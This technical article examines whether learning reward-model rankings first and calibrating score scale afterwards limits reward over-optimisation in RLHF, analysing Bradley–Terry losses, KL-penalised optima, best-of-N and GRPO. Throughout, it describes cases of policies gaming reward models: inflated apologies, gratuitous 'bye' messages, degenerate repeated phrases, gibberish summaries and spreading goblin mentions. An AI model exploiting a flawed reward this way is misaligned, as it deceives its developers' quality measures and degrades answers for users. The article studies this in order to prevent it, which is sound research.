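# Ranking first and calibrating scale afterwards: does it reduce reward over-optimisation?

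## Reward models, their optimisation and how it goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers fit it to judgements made by people or by another AI system, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is now one part of a longer process in which developers also teach models from example responses and train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, for instance in summaries, advice and ordinary conversation.

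Most reward models learn from comparisons. A comparison records which of two responses somebody thought was better, but gives little information about how much better. Training a language model with the reward model nevertheless uses the size of the scores, and sometimes produces a language model that earns high scores with bad responses. One suggested remedy is to fit the reward model in two steps, first learning the order of responses and then setting the scale of the scores.

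### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, and that preference is all a reward model has to learn from. The record would look the same if the second answer had been only slightly better phrased.

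Some studies record how strongly people prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and agreed with themselves in 68% of 75 comparisons. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time where they had first answered "much better", and 58.6% of the time where they had answered "slightly better". With only ten people, the exact rates deserve little weight, but even the order in such data seems noisy, especially where the responses are close.

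The alternative is to collect ratings, in which a person gives each response a number on its own, say from 1 to 5. A rating does carry magnitude, but people use the numbers very differently. When experts rated aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Comparisons gave somewhat better agreement. The rank correlation between an individual expert and the group, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. This is a modest advantage in one domain, but it fits the usual reason for preferring comparisons. Time may not be much of an obstacle to collecting magnitudes, since labellers for *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reported that putting a value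 on the difference between two responses took them only 6–10% longer than choosing one.

Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single score. They then train the network to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the other. The standard measure of error for this training is a pairwise ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. This loss usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a specific relationship between that difference and the probability that one response is preferred.

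The order of reward scores is which response scores higher, and their magnitude is by how much. A monotone transformation applies a strictly increasing function to every score, which can change the magnitude but not the order. For example, cubing scores of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 8 and 27. The ranking is the same, but the top response's lead over the next grows from 1 to 19. The proof in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) is that if $g$ is strictly increasing, then $s_i > s_j$ exactly when $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$, so every pairwise comparison stays the same.

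### Training a policy on the scores

The language model in training is called the policy. It starts as a copy of a reference policy, typically a model that already follows instructions, and training moves it away from that starting point. Liu and colleagues write the standard objective as the average reward minus a charge for the distance moved:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

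Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response drawn from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the weight $\beta$, and it is meant to stop the policy from drifting into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

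The objective shows why the magnitude of the scores matters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of average reward offsets ten units of divergence. Doubling every score makes the same improvement offset twenty units, although no response changes rank.

Most of this optimisation uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and makes those that earn more reward than expected more probable. A second learned model, called the critic, estimates the expected reward. PPO also limits how far any single update can shift the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others, by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

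Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The developer draws N responses from a fixed model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation cannot change it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models after the experiments and noted that this did not affect best-of-N. The method still moves the distribution of responses away from the reference, by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ in KL divergence, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

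### When the score and the quality come apart

Training optimises the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward because it stands in for actual quality. To see whether training is working, researchers need a better measure of quality, the gold reward. Fresh human judgement would be ideal but is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy while measuring the gold score at every step. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and much of the literature also calls it reward hacking.

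Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that their reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. When the policy sampled such responses, they received inflated rewards, and the reinforcement learning algorithm made them more probable. The next round therefore contained more apologies, and the cycle continued until the training run collapsed.

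Huang and colleagues do not trace where the reward model learned to overrate apologies. Perhaps the preferred responses in its training data apologised more often. The error would then have been hard to detect before the policy was trained, because a reward model that overrates apologies can still predict most held-out comparisons correctly if apologies are rare in them. Training the policy against that reward model then makes apologies common. Liu and colleagues make the general point that accuracy on the responses people compared does not guarantee accuracy on the responses an optimised policy produces, because optimisation favours responses whose scores overstate their quality.

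The source of the error is easier to see in another case. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained partly on a prediction of which messages would receive a "love" reaction from users. People tend to give that reaction when ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% before this training to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

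Some failures are far more blatant. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes a response to a prompt asking for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response names no company and mostly repeats variations on the phrase "ensure transparency and ensure integrity". Its proxy reward was 7.1 and its gold reward was −0.9. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an over-optimised policy produced near-identical gibberish as summaries of quite different posts, and several of the summaries were built around the non-word "postponees".

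Rewards also go wrong in released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but the mentions also spread to responses where users had not selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without either word. Since these responses answered the same problem, the result suggests that the reward ranked them wrongly.

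The apology case is less clear in this respect. The reward model may have scored an apology above a correct answer, which is an error of order. Or it may have ranked most responses sensibly but given apologies such a large bonus that they dominated the average, which is more an error of magnitude. A method that fixes one of these errors may not fix the other.

### Order first, scale second

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch behind these problems in *GOPO*. Reward models learn relative preferences, so they are better at ranking responses than at scoring how good each one is in absolute terms. Policy optimisation nonetheless relies on the size of those scores.

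Learning the ranking and the scale separately has a precedent in ordinary regression, the prediction of a number from data. *CAIRO* (Vanhems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual squared-error objective mixes learning the order with learning the scale, and that this makes models vulnerable to outliers and heavy-tailed noise. Its method first learns a scoring function from a ranking loss that ignores scale. It then recovers the scale by isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed values.

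With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $e^{-x}$, errors above 10 occur about once in 22,000 cases, and errors above 20 about once in 485 million. If the chance is instead $1/x^2$ (for $x$ above 1), the same errors occur once in 100 cases and once in 400. A few extreme errors can then dominate a squared-error fit, and an optimiser that searches for the highest score may also find them quickly.

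Applied to language models, the method would first learn the order of responses from comparisons. It would then calibrate the scores by fitting a monotone map from them to human ratings, so that responses with a predicted value of 4 have an average rating of 4. Some versions would set the scale in other ways, for instance with a fixed function that levels off.

Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer a score of 2 and a pointless apology a score of 6. Rescaling both scores with the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, gives about 0.88 and 0.998. The apology's lead shrinks from 4 points to about 0.12, so with the same KL penalty the policy has much less to gain by apologising. But the apology still ranks first, so best-of-N would still choose it, and a policy trained for longer, or with a smaller $\beta$, might well end up apologising everywhere.

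The question is whether setting the scale in a separate step raises the true quality a policy can reach before it starts exploiting the reward model, or only changes how fast the exploitation happens. Slower exploitation would be useful, since developers stop training at some point, but less so if they could get the same delay by raising $\beta$ or stopping sooner.

Researchers have defended four broad answers. The first is to bound the reward, so that no response can earn an unlimited score. The second, from Choi and colleagues, is to discard the magnitudes and give the optimiser only ranks. The third is to use magnitudes, but only if developers learn them from ratings after the ranking is in place. The fourth is to repair the ranking itself, on the view that the damage comes from bad responses ranked above good ones.

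## What a pairwise loss determines about reward scores

Depending on the conditions, a pairwise loss can determine only the order of the reward scores, determine the size of every gap between them, or make the gaps grow for as long as training continues. The argument for setting the scale of a reward separately usually starts from the claim that the loss determines only the order, which is true only in the first case.

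### The Bradley–Terry and RankNet losses

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first of two responses to a prompt $x$ wins with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. Statisticians call the function $\sigma$ the link. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to work by Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952.

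Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one labelled pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's.

The RankNet loss comes from research on ranking search results. It starts from a target probability $\bar P$ that the first item is better, and measures how far the predicted probability is from the target:

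$$-\bar P \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\bar P)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first item's score minus the second's. If the label records only that the first item won, $\bar P$ is 1, the second term is zero and the Bradley–Terry loss remains. The two losses also agree when several people judge the same pair. If 73% of them choose the first item, the average of their Bradley–Terry losses is the RankNet loss with $\bar P = 0.73$. The losses differ only when the target comes from another source, such as a label of "slightly better".

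### Noisy labels and a logistic link

Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. The slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. It is zero only where the predicted win rate equals the real one, at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of winning, so with enough labels for each pair, the loss determines the gaps between scores as well as their order.

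If response A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 88%, the score gaps are 1 and 2, so scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit. The gap between A and C is then 3, which implies that A beats C 95% of the time. Tripling the scores to 9, 6 and 0 keeps the order but raises the predicted rate at which A beats B to 95%, although people chose A only 73% of the time.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C | Average |
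|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer the first | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | |
| Loss with many labels, scores 3, 2, 0 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Loss with many labels, scores 9, 6, 0 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Loss with one label per pair, scores 3, 2, 0 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Loss with one label per pair, scores 9, 6, 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

With many labels, tripling raises the average loss from 0.38 to 0.67. That is barely better than giving all three responses the same score, which costs 0.69. (The last two rows assume that every single label went to the better response.)

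The loss cannot determine the level of the scores, because it depends only on the differences between them, and adding the same number to every score leaves those differences unchanged. Developers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so this number can be different for every prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write it as a function $C(x)$, because the scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + C(x)$ have exactly the same loss. They point out that $C(x)$ matters once someone applies a non-linear transformation to the scores. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0 and 1, and two responses of the same quality to another prompt score 5 and 6 because $C(x)$ is 5 higher. The logistic function reduces the difference of 1 to 0.23 for the first pair and to 0.004 for the second. To remove $C(x)$, they subtract the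 score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation.

Fang and colleagues describe the issue with a graph that links two items whenever someone has compared them. If the graph is connected, fixing one constant determines all the scores. When people compare only responses to the same prompt, the responses to each prompt form a separate part of the graph with its own constant. A neural network still produces some level for every prompt because it uses the same parameters throughout, but the loss doesn't make that level meaningful. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report that the scores from one of their Bradley–Terry models ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark. They advise comparing such scores only between responses to the same prompt.

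Gaps within a prompt are not equally reliable either, because larger gaps are harder to estimate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that the estimated gaps converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided the network is suitably restricted. But the error in a gap is roughly the error in the win rate $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$. Misjudging the win rate by one percentage point moves the gap by 0.04 when $p$ is 0.5, and by about 1 when $p$ is 0.99.

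The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how much people agree on which answer is better, which need not match the difference in quality. If two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, so the log-odds are large even though the improvement is tiny.

### A wrong or unknown link

Log-odds give the correct score gaps only if the link is logistic. Sun and colleagues describe one set of assumptions that makes it logistic. Each response has a true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the same win rates imply different gaps, though the change is small except for extreme pairs. A win rate of 0.88 corresponds to a gap 2.0 times as large as a win rate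 of 0.73 does under the logistic link, and 1.9 times as large under the normal one. For a win rate of 0.999, the factors are 6.9 and 5.0.

Simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compared a Bradley–Terry fit with an estimator that leaves the link unspecified. When the noise was not standard logistic, the Bradley–Terry estimate for one item was off by more than 0.16 on average, while the flexible estimator had almost no bias. When the noise was logistic, the Bradley–Terry fit was usually less biased.

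So comparisons can sometimes determine more than the order of the scores, even when the link is unknown. If the win rate is an increasing function of the score difference, two pairs with the same win rate must have the same gap. With enough responses and comparisons, these equalities fix the relative sizes of all the gaps, which determines the scores up to an affine transformation. Reward-model data are much too sparse for this without further assumptions. If we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, the comparisons determine only the order. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, instead trains the policy directly under an unknown link, arguing that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy.

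Even the order of the scores can be wrong. Suppose A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, while B wins 95% of its comparisons with C. Perhaps A is a different kind of answer that people find hard to compare with the others. A wins most of its comparisons with each rival, but a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first. The fit ranks responses by total wins, and in a round with one comparison of each pair, B averages 1.40 wins and A averages 1.10. The model cannot reproduce these win rates because it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as both of those win rates.

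*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who fall back on defaults, such as preferring familiar formats or concise answers, when they do not give a comparison their full attention. It proves that Bradley–Terry scores can represent the labels exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, as 1 + 2 − 3 does in the first example. If they do not, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking people would give after deliberation. Scores that fit exactly can also misrank responses, because a consistent default can produce log-odds that sum to zero. The order then reflects the default wherever it outweighs the difference in quality.

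### The argument that order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept that magnitudes are fragile but argue that a reward model does not need them. They assume only that annotators are more likely to be right when the difference in quality is larger. Training then aims to maximise order consistency, the probability that the reward model orders a pair as the annotator did. One way to do this is to use the Bradley–Terry loss. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won its comparison, and to use the log-odds of that prediction as the score.

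They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order, but the conditions are demanding. In one setting of the theorem's parameters, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators have to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, the share of pairs the model is guaranteed to order correctly is somewhat less than 75%. Human labels are far noisier than this, so the theorem is weak support for the approach in practice.

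The experiments are more persuasive. They cover more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, although the Bradley–Terry models were ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts helped too, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the larger differences in quality between such responses. (Comparisons of this kind also join up the separate constants $C(x)$.)

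All these runs judged a reward model by best-of-N (with N = 500), which uses only the ranking of the scores and ignores their magnitudes, so the experiments could not have detected harm from bad magnitudes. Sun and colleagues write that a monotone transformation "won't affect optimization results", which is correct for best-of-N but not for training with a KL penalty.

### One label per pair

Developers rarely collect many labels for the same pair, and Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in a single comparison. The loss for such a pair is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which keeps falling as the score gap $\Delta$ grows and never reaches a minimum. If the scores put every training pair in the right order, the data are separable, and multiplying all the scores by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. In the example with A, B and C, tripling the scores cuts the average loss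 from 0.16 to 0.02, although the tripled scores badly overstate the true win rates.

With one label per pair, training can also produce the wrong order with the same confidence. In the example, three independent labels would all match the true order about 61% of the time. The label for A against B has a 27% chance of favouring B. If it does and the other two labels are right, the data are still separable, and the scores can grow without limit with B on top.

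Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. The best-fitting scores are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that beat one in the other. The condition fails if a response won its only comparison, because no other response beat it. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large scores.

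The problem is less severe in a neural network because its scores can't vary independently. If the network represents two pairs similarly and they have opposite labels, widening the gap for one raises the loss on the other. Many similar pairs then act like repeated labels for one pair, and the gaps again settle near the log-odds. The convergence proof of Sun and colleagues depends on this kind of restriction. But a large network trained for long enough can fit each label individually, and then the scale depends mostly on when training stops and how strong the regularisation is.

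In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 32,768 pairs with labels simulated by a much larger reward model, and varied the share of pairs labelled as ties. A model built on Gemma 2 2B ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly when trained without ties, and 94.7% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties. Although the two models ranked almost equally well, the cross-entropy between their predictions and the larger model's probabilities was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with them. Giving every response the same score would have achieved 0.69, so the size of the score gaps in the model trained without ties was a much worse guide to those probabilities than no gaps at all. Ties help because the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal and rises as they move apart, which limits the scale of the scores.

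### Hidden states and overfitting

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for where in the network this growth happens. A reward model's score is the product of a final weight vector and the hidden state, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and response. During training, the length (norm) of the weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing and became more variable. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main cause of what they call over-optimisation, by which they mean that the reward model itself overfits, so its accuracy improves on familiar data and stalls or falls elsewhere.

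Their remedy adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss, so that the scores in a batch sum to roughly zero. They trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. Four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. On new prompts, one plain Bradley–Terry model had a rank correlation with the gold standard of 0.705 for responses from familiar models and 0.587 for responses from new ones. The models trained with the penalty matched the gold standard most closely on all four test sets. A variant that deliberately widened the gaps between scores did worse than the plain loss, which fits the diagnosis. But dividing out the size of the scores did worse still, so the size seems to carry some useful information.

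In reinforcement learning against the plain reward model, the gold score levelled off in the second half of training, but with the penalty it kept rising. The results at a larger scale are more mixed. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and the heaviest penalty, accuracy on the hard pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A policy trained with a lighter penalty won 9.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for length, against 8.41% with the plain reward model. Its responses were also about 40% shorter than those of the model it started from, which is a clearer gain than the 0.6 points in win rate.

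The explanation of why the penalty works is less convincing than the results. The penalty sets the overall level of the scores, which the pairwise loss leaves free. It does not directly limit the gaps between scores, since +50 and −50 average to zero and incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues measured a narrower spread of hidden-state norms with the penalty, but the penalty must cause this indirectly, perhaps by preventing the network from raising all its scores together.

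### Putting strength of preference into the loss

If annotators also record how much better a response is, the loss can use that information. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people usually judged each pair and chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which count as strengths $m$ of 1, 2 and 3. Their agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate, at 0.489, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers discarded outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner.

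They then compared the plain loss with two modified ones. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, is $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, where $m$ is the strength of the preference, so a stronger preference needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss is $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which is equivalent to repeating a pair $m$ times. Some ranking losses for real-valued targets similarly weight pairs by the difference between the targets. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 6,766 training pairs, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better response, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses reached 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%.

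A gain of about one point is useful, but RewardBench tests only how responses are ranked. Neither modified loss solves the scale problem, because both keep falling as the score gap in a correctly ordered pair grows.

Liu, Pan and colleagues use the strength of a preference as the target probability in the RankNet formula. If "slightly better" means 0.75, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and rises if the gap grows further. In their simulations, moving from two levels of feedback to five raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model, and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. Accuracy on data like the training set barely changed. The simulated labels were correct on average by construction, so human labels would probably improve accuracy less. To make the probabilities meaningful, the researchers suggest telling annotators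 that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The spelling mistake doesn't fit this definition well, because almost everyone would agree on the preference even though it is slight.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit a series of thresholds along with the scores, so the model learns from the data which score gaps each label covers. A gap between the first and second positive thresholds might correspond to "slightly better", and a gap beyond the last one to "much better". The labels then constrain the relative sizes of the gaps but not the overall scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training gap falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a constant above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds.

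The version with the same thresholds in both directions had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, and simpler methods did best in most of the rest. In one comparison on RewardBench, it made 282 errors and a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. When it made an error, it scored the wrong response higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. The smaller margin is harder to interpret than the drop in errors, because the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of the scores. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would have reduced its margin just as much without correcting any errors.

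Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the scale can be fitted after the reward model is trained. They froze reward models trained with the margin loss, the scaled loss or soft labels, then fitted thresholds to their score gaps. On 448 test pairs, the best of these came within one level of the human label 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model that learned scores and thresholds together. This is evidence against strictly separating order and scale, but it does not test the two-step method directly. The frozen models had already used strength of preference in training, and the second step fitted thresholds for gaps between responses, whereas the two-step method would fit a curve from individual scores to ratings.

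## How optimisation methods use the size of a reward

A poorly determined reward scale does harm only if the optimisation method uses it. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores. GRPO also depends on how the scores in a group are spaced, and PPO on their overall level and scale. The standard objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, is the easiest place to start because its optimum has an exact formula.

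### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute that into the objective:

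$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The solution is therefore unique, as Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign*. This reweighting is usually called exponential tilting.

The formula multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_0)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward one point higher multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Wang and colleagues give an example with $\beta = 1$, in which one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. If the reference answer is already good, a person would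 hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly notes that tilting can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality.

The constant $C(x)$ that a pairwise loss leaves undetermined does not affect the policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. When Wang and colleagues only subtracted a reference score from each reward, training gave the same results as with the raw reward.

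Multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula. A developer can therefore undo any change in the reward's units by retuning $\beta$.

The formula also shows what a bounded reward can guarantee. Suppose the highest reward for a prompt exceeds the lowest by $B$. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, so it is at least as large as the value of $e^{r/\beta}$ for the lowest reward. It follows that

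$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \le e^{B/\beta}$$

A bound $B$ on the reward restrains the policy only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to $B$. Optimisation can make a response, or a set of responses such as all those with a pointless apology, at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as probable as before. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is a factor of 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raises it to 485 million, which in practice is no limit.

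### An example with one overrated response

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives a vague answer with probability 0.50, a good answer with probability 0.49 and a pointless apology with probability 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 6, so it orders the two answers correctly but badly overrates the apology. The table shows the optimal policy for the raw scores and for the scores after applying the logistic function, usually called the sigmoid in this literature. The sigmoid turns 0, 1 and 6 into 0.500, 0.731 and 0.998.

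| Reward | $\beta$ | Vague answer | Good answer | Apology | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Raw scores | 1 | 8.5% | 22.7% | 68.8% | 2.58 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 44.1% | 54.5% | 1.5% | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.2% | 19.2% | 80.7% | 3.35 |

At $\beta = 1$, the sigmoid reduces the apology's probability from 69% to 1.5%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the apology's probability is 81% even with the sigmoid, because it still has the highest score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring response approaches 100%.

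### Which changes leave each method unaffected

In practice, developers obtain a policy with a particular algorithm, and algorithms use reward scores differently. One way to compare them is by which changes to the scores don't affect their results.

| Method | Changes that make no difference | What it uses besides order |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Nothing |
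| Rank-based advantages | The same as best-of-N | Nothing |
| GRPO | Any affine transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Relative spacing within a group |
| Exact optimum under a KL penalty | Adding a constant for each prompt | Score gaps, relative to $\beta$ |
| PPO | None exactly | Level, scale and spacing |

Best-of-N returns the apology in the example whenever it is among the samples. That happens 8% of the time for N = 8 and 63% for N = 100. These rates would be the same if the apology scored 1.01 instead of 6.

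The tilting formula can still describe best-of-N. If no two responses tie, keeping the best of N samples multiplies the probability of a response by about $N q^{N-1}$, where $q$ is the share of reference-policy responses it scores higher than. This is exponential tilting with reward $\log q$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Balashankar and colleagues point out that using $\log q$ as the reward recovers the objective for training a policy to imitate best-of-N. The ranks therefore determine the scale in best-of-N, and no response can become more than N times as probable.

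Rank-based advantages in reinforcement learning also depend only on the order of the rewards, not their size. The method of Choi and colleagues always assigns an advantage of 2 to the highest-scoring response in a group, −2 to the lowest, and evenly spaced values between them to the others.

### GRPO and the largest possible advantage

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its standardised score within its group of $G$ responses. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the response more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly:

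$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Adding a constant to every reward changes $\bar r$ by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies both the numerator and $s$ by that constant. Neither changes the advantages.

Standardising also limits how large an advantage can be. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to $G$. If the largest is $a$, the other $G-1$ must add up to $-a$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

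$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

For a group of eight, the cap is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, using the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. The cap is then $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, or about 2.47 for a group of eight, which is the figure in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

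A group reaches the cap when all but one of its responses get the same reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, if $k$ of $G$ responses succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which equals the cap when $k$ is 1. If seven responses score 0 and one scores 6, the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, and they would be the same if the outlier scored 6,000. In this sense, GRPO already bounds the reward, at least within a single update.

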